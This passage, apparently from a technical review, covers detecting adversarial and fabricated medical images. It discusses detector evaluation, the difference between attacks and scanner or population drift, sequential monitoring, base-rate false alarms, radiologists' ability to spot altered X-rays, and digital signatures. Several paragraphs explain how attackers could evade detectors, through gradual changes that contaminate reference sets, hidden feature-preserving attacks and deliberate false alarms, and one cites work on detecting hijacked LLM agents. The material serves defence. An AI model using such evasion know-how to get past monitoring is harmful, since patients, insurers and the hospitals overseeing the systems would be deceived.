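Another reply is that real attackers may know little about the target system, which can help the defender considerably. When Kaya and colleagues prepared their attack on one network and used it on another of the same design, its success rate fell from 97% to 46%. A window test of 100 images at the most revealing layer then caught 84% of the attacks, up from 3%. But a defender may not know in advance which layer to examine, and the average detection rate over all layers was only 20%.

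Yao and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which the attacker knew only the medical model's design, and they raised the cap to 4/256. On retinal photographs with a ResNet-50, the hidden attack fooled the model 68% of the time, and no detector had an AUC above 0.78. On chest X-rays, the attack succeeded 76% of the time, but kernel density had an AUC of 0.89 and Mahalanobis distance 0.86. The attacker's substitute models used the same training data as the real ones, so an outsider without those data would probably do worse.

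Limiting the attacker's knowledge does not always protect the defender. Carlini and Wagner split a set of digits between attacker and defender, and the attacker still evaded the extra-class detector 98% of the time. Grosse and colleagues wrote that their detector was at least 60% accurate against attacks prepared on a substitute model. Yet in their results for blood samples, one logistic regression with the extra class handled only 12% of such attacks correctly at the strongest setting.

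A hospital cannot count on secrecy either. A company sells the same product to many customers, so a dishonest clinic could buy a copy and study it. Yao and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know which detector was in use, so keeping only the detector secret would not have stopped their attacks.

### What a fair test of a detector requires

Researchers should attack the detector as well as the medical model. Carlini and Wagner recommended this in 2017, and *GraphRectify* (2026), which moves detectors from one network to another, applies the same standard. The attack must also be strong, since a failed attempt may show only that the attacker's method was poor. Other researchers can try better methods if the code is public, but the developers of seven of the ten detectors tested in 2017 had not released their code.

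A test should report how often the attacks fool the medical model and check that the changes they make to inputs stay within a sensible limit. Tramèr describes a detector for adversarial images of digits whose developers allowed changes of up to 8.9 in Euclidean distance. That is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attack could turn a 3 into a real 8.

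Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, because accuracy alone does not separate missed attacks from false alarms.

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave the original classifier unchanged and train a second network to label images correctly even when they have been altered. The detector flags an image if the second network assigns a low probability to the classifier's answer. In effect, it detects attacks by being a more robust classifier, as Tramèr's proof would suggest. The second network classified 86% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 93% for the original.

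The detector's AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.79 against an attacker who knew both networks and could change each pixel by up to 8/255. It caught 21.5% of successful attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1% and 39% at a rate of 5%. It did about equally well against two attack methods that were not used in training but had the same pixel limit.

When the cap applied to the straight-line distance instead, the detector caught only 1.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a false-alarm rate of 1%. On STL-10, another collection of photographs, it caught 47% with the straight-line cap and 29% with the other cap. Testing only one type of perturbation or one data set would not have revealed these differences.

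Researchers can also use Tramèr's calculation to check a detector without a new attack. Suppose a chest X-ray model is wrong on 6% of clean images, and its detector flags 3% of clean images and misses 5% of attacks at ε = 2/255. The system would handle at least 100 − 6 − 3 − 5 = 86% of X-rays correctly, whatever the attacker did within that limit. This implies that a classifier trained on the same data could reach 86% accuracy against attacks at ε = 1/255. If no known classifier for these X-rays comes close, the researchers should look for a stronger attack before they trust the detector.

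## Telling an attack from ordinary change in clinical data

A statistical detector finds differences, and an attack is only one possible cause. When a hospital replaces an X-ray machine, the new images look different but show the same diseases. Statisticians call this a covariate shift, a change in the inputs that leaves the correct diagnosis for any given input the same. *Improving Robustness and Reliability in Medical Image Classification with Latent-Guided Diffusion* (2023) also describes an adversarial attack as a covariate shift, since the attacker changes the image but not the disease.

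### Harmless causes of change

*Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* lists new diseases such as COVID-19, new imaging methods, new software versions and adjusted scanning procedures among the causes of shift. The table adds other causes and shows which scores each cause is likely to change, judging by how the scores work.

| Change | Effect on the data | Scores most likely to move |
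|---|---|---|
| New scanner, software or protocol | Different contrast, noise or sharpness in every scan from one machine | Feature distances, especially in early layers; MMD on features |
| Stronger compression | Less fine detail, faint block edges | Frequency-based scores; early-layer features |
| Different patients | A new mix of images that are each normal | Window tests, but few single-image scores |
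| More cases of a known disease | More positive answers from the model | Window tests on the model's outputs |
| A new disease | Some images that fit no known class | Kernel density, Mahalanobis distance |
| Rare anatomy or an implant | A few very unusual images | Single-image scores, but hardly any window test |

Loose electrodes and similar faults do the same to heart and brain signals.

### Changes in outputs and changes in features

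*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compares two kinds of window test on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. One compares the medical model's class probabilities, and the other computes MMD on image features.

The output test was best at detecting changes in how common a disease was, while feature tests missed more than half of them. The feature tests did better on changes in the images themselves. The output test detected only 25% of changes in the mix of scanners with 250 mammography exams, but nearly all the feature tests detected at least 80%. On chest X-rays, the output test detected fewer than 5% of changes in the ratio of men to women.

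The source of the features also mattered. When the share of women on chest X-rays fell from 44% to 25%, features from the medical model failed to reveal the change even in large samples. Training a network to find pneumonia does little to make it retain other information. Features from networks trained without labels revealed 85% of changes in the sex ratio with 250 images and all of them with 1,000.

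Roschewitz and colleagues then used the two tests together to identify the kind of shift. Suppose 10% of the reference X-rays show pneumonia, and the model's outputs suggest that the share this month is 20%. The method redraws the reference set so that 20% of its images show pneumonia, then repeats the feature test. If the difference disappears, only the prevalence of the disease has changed. If it remains, the images themselves have changed, and the method also reports a change in prevalence if the outputs differed before the redrawing but not after it.

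With 500 new images, the method correctly identified 85% of changes in disease frequency and 89% of changes in scanner or image source. With 1,000 images, it identified 85% of mixed changes. But it cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population without further information, and it has no category for attacks. It would probably classify both an attack that made healthy patients look ill and a new scanner that arrived during a flu season as mixed changes.

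### How many images it takes to notice a change

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, studied how the maker of an eye-screening product could detect that hospitals were using it on different patients or with worse images. They simulated these changes using 130,486 retinal photographs. Their best method trains a neural network to tell old images from new ones. If the network can do this for images it was not trained on, the two groups must differ.

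Each cell in the table gives the detection rate of this classifier test, followed by that of an MMD test that learns its own kernel. The MMD test used smaller versions of the photographs to save memory.

| Change | 10 images | 50 images | 100 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More patients with other conditions | 36% / 11% | 97% / 26% | 100% / 40% | 100% / 100% |
| Lower image quality | 14% / 8% | 47% / 12% | 81% / 15% | 100% / 42% |
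| Different balance of the sexes | 6% / 8% | 4% / 9% | 8% / 12% | 4% / 18% |

These numbers exclude the training images, 1,000 from the old data and 1,000 from the new. With 30,000 training images, the classifier test detected 79% of changes in the sex ratio, but 100 training images and 50 test images were enough when the new photographs were worse than any in the old data.

When only the mix of patients changes, no single photograph is unusual, so a detector that scores photographs one at a time would miss the change.

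Changes in the patient population can also take thousands of X-rays to detect. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario. With 4,000 images in each group, an MMD test on features and outputs detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. The test also detected a 40% increase in men at that sample size, but with 500 images it detected none of the increases in men that the researchers tried.

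USAD, the test based on the spread of features, needed only ten photographs to detect a standard attack when every image was attacked. A sudden, strong alarm is therefore unlikely to come from a gradual change in the patient population. But a new camera can cause an alarm just as quickly, and a hidden or occasional attack may take as long to detect as a gradual change in patients.

A hospital can also add up small deviations over time instead of testing each window separately. This is the idea behind the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a tool from statistical process control, which factories use to notice when a machine goes out of adjustment. If xᵢ is the average suspicion score on day i and μ is its normal value, the chart for upward changes plots

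Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ − k).

The allowance k, often half a standard deviation of the daily score, keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, often four standard deviations. If the score settles exactly one standard deviation above normal, S grows by half a standard deviation a day and passes the limit on day nine. A simpler chart that raises an alarm only when one day's score lies more than three standard deviations from normal would take 44 days on average to detect the same change.

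Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues at the FDA tested both charts on a simulated clinic that receives 100 CT slices a day (*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, 2024). In the first month, up to 1% of the slices showed the body in the wrong plane, and in the second month 3% to 5% did. The CUSUM chart raised an alarm two days after the change. The simpler chart raised one on day 34, but its readings on most later days were back within the limits.

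An attacker who altered four scans a day would create a similar pattern. Zhou and colleagues' window tests had little power when only 1% or 2% of images were adversarial. A CUSUM chart might do better because it accumulates evidence over weeks. However, an adversarial scan may hardly differ from a normal one, unlike a slice in the wrong plane.

Zamzmi and colleagues also added children's X-rays to a stream of adult ones, and the chart raised an alarm. They caution that the alarm cannot be attributed to age alone, since the children's images also came from another site and might differ in technique.

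Process control charts also give many signals in ordinary use. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* (van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Dutch hospital used these charts to monitor software that outlines organs for radiotherapy. In six months the charts flagged 93 outliers, 16 sudden shifts and one gradual drift.

### Real changes that do no harm

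An alarm can be correct even if the medical model has not become less accurate. In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) followed all 90,581 chest X-ray exams at Massachusetts General Hospital from July 2019 to June 2021. Their score, MMC+, compares the latest 30 days with the last three months of 2019, combining changes in the images, the model's outputs and the metadata stored with each image.

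MMC+ raised no false alarms before the COVID-19 pandemic and crossed its threshold 27 days after Massachusetts declared an emergency. The model it monitored became worse at recognising enlarged hearts but better at recognising lung opacities. Its performance on collapsed lungs stayed within its normal range, although that range was wide. Merkow and colleagues call a high MMC+ score a sensitive but not specific sign of changed performance. In Ontario, Kore and colleagues found that the first wave of the pandemic barely changed their model's overall AUC, although their test detected the shift in the data.

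Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, showed that a statistical test can detect changes that do not affect a model's answers. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring, rotating or brightening them, and compared windows of 200 images. A test on the model's features raised an alarm in 97% of cases and a test on its outputs in 52%, with false-alarm rates of 3% to 7% on clean images. They then changed the features only in directions that the model's last layer ignores, so its answers stayed the same. The feature test detected all six of these changes.

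A successful attack must move the features in a direction that the last layer uses. Badea and colleagues could measure this direction because they had the original of every altered image, but a hospital would not have the originals, so it could not use this measurement to tell attacks from harmless shifts. The hospital could check whether the overall distribution of answers has changed, but an attacker who made ten healthy patients look ill and ten ill patients look healthy would leave that distribution almost the same.

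### Methods carried over from everyday photographs

Researchers have developed many detectors for inputs that differ from a model's training data, mostly using everyday photographs. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 of them on 14 medical data sets, which contain microscope images of tumour tissue, videos of surgery, and scans (mostly MRI). The table gives AUCs for four of the methods. The last column is an average for unfamiliar content that still resembles the training data, such as cells from another type of cancer.

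| Method | Tissue, other scanners | Surgery, smoke in view | Brain MRI, other scanner or setting | Unfamiliar content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, several layers | 0.99 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last inner layer | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Dropout-based score | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

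The best method is Lee and colleagues' detector for unusual and adversarial inputs. Its success came largely from the network's early layers, which respond to differences in scanner and stain. It did much worse when the unfamiliar cells came from the same scanner and laboratory as the training data. Its AUC of 0.99 on images from other scanners makes it excellent for monitoring drift, but a hospital that used it to look for attacks would flag nearly every image from a new machine.

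Feature-based methods generally did better on the medical images, while methods based on the model's outputs did better on everyday photographs. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less, so their features form tighter clusters. The models were also overconfident. One that recognised surgical instruments predicted "grasper" with an average confidence of 79% on familiar images and 94% on images from a different kind of operation.

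Detector rankings can also change between medical data sets, so a hospital cannot choose a detector from published rankings alone. In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*, Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025) trained a model on CT images of abdominal organs and tested detectors on other kinds of medical image. Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.65, and ReAct, which limits unusually high feature values before the model computes its answer, had 0.87. In the OpenMIBOOD averages, Mahalanobis distance did better, with 0.79 against 0.59 for ReAct.

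Some anomalies are also systematically harder to detect. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 methods on images with added objects, such as ink marks on skin. Most methods were better at detecting objects that resembled what the medical model was trained to detect. With Mahalanobis distance, the AUC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles a skin lesion, than for black ink.

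To check the cause, the researchers added small squares to chest X-rays. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones with a model trained on ordinary X-rays, in which the heart is bright. When the researchers darkened the hearts and retrained the model, dark squares became easier to detect.

On average, the AUC of feature-based methods fell by 7.1 percentage points when the object did not resemble the target, compared with 1.5 points for methods that use the model's final layers. Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to differences in features that normally vary a lot, and the features that responded to ink colour tended to vary in this way. Missing these marks matters because purple ink lowered the model's accuracy by 20 percentage points. Removing the most colour-sensitive directions from the features narrowed the gap for several methods. Anthony and colleagues did not test adversarial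 patches, but an attacker who puts a patch on a camera lens could choose a colour unlike a lesion's.

### Clues to the cause

A hospital can remove some harmless differences by keeping a separate reference set for each scanner or site. A scan from an old machine then doesn't look suspicious just because most of the stored scans came from a newer one. But this leaves fewer scans in each set. Dividing 1,000 stored scans equally among five machines raises the smallest possible conformal p-value from about 0.001 to about 0.005. A newly installed machine has no reference set at first, when its images are most likely to cause alarms.

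Metadata can explain many alarms. A DICOM file normally records the scanner model, the software version and the patient's age and sex. *CheXstray* (2022), the forerunner of MMC+, monitored such entries alongside image appearance and model outputs. If the images change on the same day as the software version, the update is the likely cause. If they change while the metadata stay the same, an attack becomes more plausible, but ink marks and other visible objects usually leave no trace in the metadata either. An attacker who can write to the archive might also alter the metadata, or wait for a software update before starting.

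Which scans are affected may also help distinguish an attack from ordinary change. A new scanner changes every image it takes, but a fraudulent clinic would alter only the images that support its claims.

Another approach is to compare changes in pixels with changes in features. A standard attack changes each pixel by a few grey levels at most but changes the features a lot, whereas a new scanner may change both. In the USAD experiments, batches with a harmless shift and batches with an attack had clearly different statistics. But simple pixel measures may be too crude. Zamzmi and colleagues found that average brightness, contrast and texture could not even separate chest X-rays from other medical images on their charts. The hidden attacks of Yao and colleagues also keep the features close to normal, which would largely remove the contrast between pixel changes and feature changes.

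None of the drift studies in this section included attacked images. They show that hospitals can detect change and sometimes narrow down its cause, but they give no error rate for telling an attack from a new scanner.

### Keeping the reference set up to date

At Massachusetts General Hospital, MMC+ stayed high from spring 2020 until the data ended in mid-2021. The X-rays never returned to their 2019 pattern, so a comparison with 2019 kept raising the alarm. An attack during those 15 months would have been hard to notice because the alarm was already on.

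Replacing old reference images with recent ones helps account for ordinary change, but it can also hide a gradual attack because altered images enter the reference set. Suppose a hospital compares each week's 100 scans with the previous week's 100, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. An attacker raises the average suspicion score by 0.05 standard deviations a week, perhaps by altering a few more scans each time. Each weekly test then has only about a 10% chance of raising an alarm. After 20 weeks the average has risen by a full standard deviation, which a comparison with the original 100 scans would almost certainly detect.

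A hospital could therefore keep a fixed set of reference images as well as a recent one. If new images differed from the fixed set but not the recent one, this would indicate slow change, which staff could investigate before replacing the old images. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends finding the root cause of an alarm before deciding on a correction, which would also prevent staff from simply resetting the detector. Ideally, each new reference image would come with a hash computed when it was captured.

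Zamzmi and colleagues write that their charts adapt thresholds to new data, but the limits they describe come from the training images and do not change. Fixed limits are safer against slow attacks, but they will go out of date.

The hospital may not have the original training images to compare new scans with. Wagner, Saha and colleagues (2025) point out in *DIsoN* that companies usually cannot send these images with the model, because of their number, patients' privacy or commercial secrecy. In their method, the hospital and the company jointly train a network to tell one new scan from the training images, and exchange only the network's parameters. If the network learns to separate the scan quickly, the scan is unusual. Because the training images stay with the company, an attacker who broke into the hospital's archive would not be able to reach them. But the two sides must train a network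 for every scan, and the training images go out of date like any other fixed set.

### Unequal false alarms between patients

A detector treats whatever is rare in its reference set as unusual, which can include scans from a minority of patients. Suppose 90% of the clean reference scans come from a majority group whose suspicion scores average 0, and the rest come from a minority group whose scores average 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A threshold that flags 5% of all clean scans will flag about 3% of the majority's scans and 20% of the minority's, a difference that the overall false-alarm rate doesn't show.

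Koch and colleagues found a related effect in window tests when they simulated hospitals whose patients all came from one ethnic group. All their tests detected the shift more easily when that group was rare in the original data. The classifier test needed at most 500 training images to detect every shift to White patients, Asian patients or patients of African descent, groups that each made up 6% to 11% of the images. For Latin American patients, who made up about 70%, it needed 2,000 training images to detect nearly every shift, and the other two tests failed. A hospital that mainly serves a minority community would therefore tend to get more alarms. These results are for whole groups, so they don't show how often a detector would flag an individual patient.

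A detector that Zamzmi and colleagues fitted to adult chest X-rays, checking one image at a time, flagged 85% of children's X-rays and 15% of adults'. It was meant to flag children's X-rays, since a model trained on adults may be unreliable for children. Lotfi and colleagues likewise built a benchmark that counts a detector as correct when it flags brain scans from children and from patients in sub-Saharan Africa.

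Such flags can protect patients if they lead a doctor to check the model's answer. In Koch's study, the eye-disease model caught 79% of the cases that needed referral in one ethnic group but only 50% in another. If the hospital instead treats each flag as a suspected attack, it may delay care for flagged patients or question their insurance claims when nobody has altered their data.

*TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, calls for monitoring by subgroup because stable overall figures can hide changes in vulnerable groups. For an attack detector, this would mean reporting the false-alarm rate for each group separately. A hospital could also equalise the rates by setting a separate threshold for each group, but it would need to know each patient's group and have enough clean scans from the smallest group.

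## Running a detector in a hospital

Researchers usually test detectors on sets in which about half the images are adversarial. In a hospital, attacks are presumably much rarer, so a far smaller share of alarms will be real. The examples below use a rate of one adversarial image in 10,000. Nobody knows the true rate, and it may be lower.

### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

The noise test of Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska caught 94.8% of attacks on medical images and flagged 3.0% of clean ones. Among 10,000 images, it would flag about 300 of the 9,999 clean ones and would have a 94.8% chance of catching the adversarial one. The share of alarms that are real is then

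0.948 / (0.948 + 300) = 0.3%.

The table applies the same two rates to 100,000 images.

| Adversarial images | Attacks caught | Clean images flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (half) | 47,400 | 1,500 | 97% |
| 1,000 (1 in 100) | 948 | 2,970 | 24% |
| 100 (1 in 1,000) | 95 | 2,997 | 3% |
| 10 (1 in 10,000) | 9 | 3,000 | 0.3% |

If one image in 10,000 is an attack, 99.7% of the detector's alarms would still be false even if it caught every attack. Reducing false alarms therefore helps far more than catching more attacks. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits its performance. For half of the hospital's alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about 1 in 10,500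 clean images.

A stricter cut-off would lower the false-alarm rate but miss more attacks. Suppose the scores of clean and adversarial images both follow normal distributions with the same spread. A detector that catches 94.8% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 3.0% would then catch only about 41% at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,500. Only 30% of its alarms would be real, so the hospital would need an even stricter cut-off.

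Showing that a detector has such a low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of data. If a detector raises no false alarms on n clean images, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,500 would take about 31,500 clean images with no false alarms. Developers often aim for much higher rates. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which describes a detector for models that take both images and text, gives 2% as an example of a target, which is 210 times as high.

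The same problem occurs when detecting AI agents that an attacker has taken over. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector had an AUC of 0.879, but if one case in 1,000 were an attack, only 0.4% of its alarms would be real. It flagged 12% of ordinary harmless cases and 39% of difficult harmless ones. A medical detector may likewise raise more false alarms on a hospital's unusual scans than on a curated research dataset.

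Checking only the images that an attacker has most reason to alter can make alarms more informative. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests this for fraud that uses faked voices or video, where a company might check only high-value transfers. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 images, of which 500 support claims for expensive surgery, and the one adversarial image is among those 500. If the insurer checks only the 500, it flags about 15 clean images instead of 300, and 6% of its alarms are real. The paper also recommends calculating the share of alarms that are real for a range of plausible attack rates, because the true rate is seldom known.

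### Windows with one adversarial image

If a hospital takes 1,000 images a day and tests them in 20 windows of 50 at the 5% significance level, it will get one false alarm a day on average. If one adversarial image arrives every ten days, it will make up only 2% of its window.

Zhou and colleagues tested windows like this with USAD and four MMD tests. When PGD had altered one photograph in a window of 50, with ε = 8/255, USAD flagged 5.0% of the windows and the other tests flagged 2% to 7%. They would flag about as many windows if none contained adversarial images. Over ten days, the hospital would have about ten false alarms and a 5% chance of catching the attack.

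Larger windows help, but only up to a point. The table gives USAD's detection rates.

| Adversarial share of the window | 50 images | 200 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 89% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 9% | 11% |

Halving the adversarial share halves the difference that the test has to detect, and detecting half the difference takes about four times as much data. For a reference set of n images and a window of m, the amount of data that counts is

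N = nm / (n + m).

The reference set in these tests had 100 images, so N was 33 for a window of 50 and 91 for a window of 1,000. It could never exceed 100, however large the window. A hospital that wants to detect rare attacks must therefore enlarge the reference set as well as the window.

Some attacks cannot be detected even with more data. Smirnov (2024), in *Detecting adversarial attacks on random samples*, studied changes to a sequence of observations and derived thresholds, based on the size and sparsity of the changes, beyond which detection is impossible.

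Grouping images by source can reduce how much clean images dilute the adversarial ones. Suppose a dishonest clinic sends an insurer 50 images a month and alters five of them. In a window of only that clinic's images, 10% are adversarial, and USAD would have a reasonable chance of detecting the attack. If the insurer mixes the clinic's images with 950 clean images from other clinics, the share falls to 0.5%. But testing every clinic separately requires many more tests, which leads to more false alarms.

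The false-alarm rate may also be higher than 5% if clean images have changed since the hospital collected its reference set. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a newer collection of everyday photographs of the same kinds of object. Variance discrepancy, one of USAD's two statistics, flagged 9.75% of these clean windows, which would mean about two false alarms a day at the hospital. When they raised the threshold so that it flagged only 1% of the new clean windows, the test still caught 99.9% of windows in which every image was adversarial. However, a higher threshold would make diluted attacks even harder to detect.

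### Repeated and sequential tests

If a hospital runs 20 tests a day at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm that day is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests. Testing each window at 5%/20 = 0.25% reduces the chance of a false alarm to at most 5% a day, or about one every 20 days.

To average only one false alarm a year, the hospital would have to test each of its 7,300 windows at a level of 1/7,300. A permutation test with 100 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/101, so it could never raise an alarm at this level. It would need at least 7,299 shuffles. The stricter level also makes attacks harder to detect.

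The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is usually less strict than Bonferroni, but it loses this advantage when only one image is adversarial. To flag a single image out of 10,000 while keeping the expected share of false alarms among flagged images at or below 10%, the hospital would need at least 99,999 held-out clean scores.

A hospital may want to test before a window is full. If it runs an ordinary test after every new image and stops at the first p-value of 0.05 or less, it will almost certainly get a false alarm eventually. A sequential test lets it check after every image without this problem.

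One kind of sequential test works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The hospital starts with a stake of 1 and updates it after each image:

Mᵢ = Mᵢ₋₁ × 1 / (2√pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the p-value of image i. Small p-values increase the stake and large ones reduce it. If all images are clean, the multiplier averages at most 1, so the bets are not favourable and the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The hospital can therefore raise an alarm at 20 and have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long it continues.

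| Image | p-value | Multiplier | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 3.5 | 31 |

The stake passes 20 at the fourth image, although the third looked normal.

During a long run of clean images, the stake typically shrinks to less than 1/10,000 after 50 images, so an attack that began then would take a long time to raise it again. The hospital can avoid this by resetting the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1, much as a CUSUM chart never falls below zero. The 5% guarantee then no longer applies, but the alarm limit still controls how often false alarms occur. With a limit of 30,000, false alarms will be at least 30,000 images apart on average, which is about a month of images at this hospital.

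If the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, a single image can multiply the stake by at most 16. Four extreme images in a row would push the stake above the limit of 30,000, but one adversarial image among thousands of clean ones would not. Sequential tests are therefore useful against a burst of attacks, but not against isolated ones.

The guarantees also require each p-value to be valid regardless of the earlier ones. P-values computed from one fixed set of held-out scores don't strictly meet this condition, so the stake may grow even without an attack.

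### What can follow an alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to have a radiologist read the scan without the AI result. With a false-alarm rate of 3.0%, the hospital would do this for 30 clean scans a day. These patients would lose the benefit of the software, and their scans might wait longer if the hospital uses AI to put urgent cases first. For a glucose monitor, the equivalent would be to withhold the insulin recommendation and ask the patient for a finger-prick test.

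If a window triggers the alarm, withholding every result would affect all 50 patients. Staff could withhold only the images that contributed most to the alarm, but the test does not guarantee that the others are clean.

Repeating the scan is harder to justify because a second X-ray or CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation, and an attacker who controls the archive may alter the new image too. If the scanner still has its original copy, staff can compare it with the copy sent to the model. Any unexplained difference would be much stronger evidence of tampering than a statistical alarm.

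Zhou and colleagues suggest that a system could also slow down requests from the source of the flagged inputs or apply defences that need more resources. The hospital or insurer should be careful about telling the sender which images it flagged, since an attacker could use this to find alterations that the detector misses. Someone could also set off false alarms on purpose so that staff stop using the AI or start ignoring the detector.

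A radiologist can sometimes prevent harm without recognising an attack. If someone has added faint noise to an X-ray of a healthy lung, the lung still looks healthy, and the radiologist can make the right diagnosis without noticing the noise. This works less well for borderline cases and fails if the attacker has changed the visible anatomy.

### Whether radiologists can recognise altered images

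In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested attacks that changed the anatomy shown in the image. They used a generative adversarial network, a type of image generator, to add cancerous tissue to healthy mammograms and remove it from others. These changes were much larger than the faint noise used in most detection experiments.

The altered images caused an AI model to misclassify 69.1% of the cases it had originally classified correctly. Removing signs of cancer from the images caused errors in 42 of 44 cases, and adding them caused errors in 209 of 319.

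Five breast-imaging specialists then judged whether each of 436 images, half of them altered, was real. Next they studied 100 examples that showed the original, the altered version and the difference between them, and judged a new set of 440 images. The table shows the results before and after this training.

| Reader's experience | Altered images recognised | Real images recognised as real |
|---|---|---|
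| 14 years | 29% / 30% | 94% / 85% |
| 13 years | 51% / 65% | 65% / 49% |
| 12 years | 35% / 51% | 100% / 97% |
| 7 years | 71% / 70% | 94% / 95% |
| Less than 1 year | 44% / 27% | 61% / 65% |

The main difficulty in having readers inspect flagged scans is accuracy rather than time. Training helped two readers recognise altered images, but one of them also became worse at recognising real ones. The least experienced reader recognised fewer altered images after training. Before training, the readers took 7 to 19 seconds per image, so inspecting 30 flagged scans a day would take less than ten minutes.

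Other studies have tested X-rays generated entirely by an AI model. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), from the Radiological Society of North America, describes one of them, which was published in the society's journal *Radiology*. Seventeen radiologists from six countries took part, and half of the study's 264 X-rays were artificial. The radiologists first rated the technical quality of images without knowing the study's purpose. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% spontaneously identified AI-generated images. Once they knew that some images were artificial, they distinguished them from real ones with an average accuracy of 75%.

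Individual accuracy ranged from 58% to 92% on X-rays made by ChatGPT, and years of experience made no difference. The artificial images often looked too perfect, with very smooth bones, unusually straight spines and clean fractures. Newer image generators may leave fewer such signs.

An attacker can also add disease to a real X-ray. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two AI models to make chest X-rays that showed disease. Four radiologists recognised 56.1% of the images made from a text description alone, but only 34.0% of those made by adding disease to a normal X-ray. Overall, they recognised 45.0% of the artificial images and wrongly called 7.6% of the real ones artificial. They did better when they saw an artificial image they had missed side by side with a real X-ray showing the same disease.

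If radiologists are equally good at spotting adversarial inputs, these rates give an estimate of how much a human check would help. Of the 300 clean images that the detector flagged, the radiologists would call about 23 altered. They would miss more than half of the attacks that the detector had caught. Only 1.8% of the images that both the detector and the radiologists flagged would be adversarial. The radiologists would probably do worse with faint noise, because the images look normal.

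Software may be better at finding fabricated images. AI or Not (2026), a company that sells such software, announced that its product detected every artificial X-ray in a test with images from the *Radiology* study, with an overall accuracy of 95%. If half the images were real, it must have wrongly flagged 10% of the real ones. The product looks for signs of AI generation, so the result does not show whether it can detect a real X-ray with a small adversarial change.

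### Digital signatures

A digital signature can show whether an image has changed, with no need for a statistical test. When the scanner saves an image, it computes the file's hash, or digital fingerprint, and signs it with a secret key. Just before the image reaches the medical model, other software recomputes the hash and uses the matching public key to check it against the signature.

A hash alone gives less protection than a signature, because an attacker who can replace both the image and its hash can make them match. To forge a signature, the attacker would also need the scanner's secret key. RSNA reports that recommended protections against artificial X-rays include signatures that are linked to the technologist who took the image and attached automatically at capture, and invisible watermarks that embed identifying information in the image.

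The table compares signatures with statistical detection.

| Situation | Digital signature | Statistical detector |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the image in the archive after signing | Reveals any change, however small | Depends on the attack |
| A patch on the lens alters the image as it is taken | Reveals nothing | May detect it |
| Malicious software in the scanner alters the image before signing | Reveals nothing | May detect it |
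| Hospital software compresses or resizes the image after signing | Check fails unless the software signs the new version | May raise a false alarm |
| Someone inserts an AI-made X-ray without a valid signature | Check fails | Depends on how realistic it is |

Digital signatures are far more reliable than a statistical detector for finding changes made after signing. Their reliability does not depend on the size of the change or on how common attacks are, and a careful attacker can't avoid detection by keeping the image's features close to normal. False alarms come mainly from faulty files and legitimate processing, which the hospital can usually trace.

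Signatures work only if every step from capture to analysis supports them. Scans from older machines or other hospitals may arrive unsigned, and the hospital must either reject them or accept a gap that an attacker can use. The software must also check the signature after the last point at which someone could alter the file. In insurance fraud, the attacker may be the clinic that takes the image. If the clinic can alter the image before its camera signs it, the signature will still be valid. A statistical detector could be useful here, but it would have to work against an attacker with a strong incentive to evade it.

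### What regulators require

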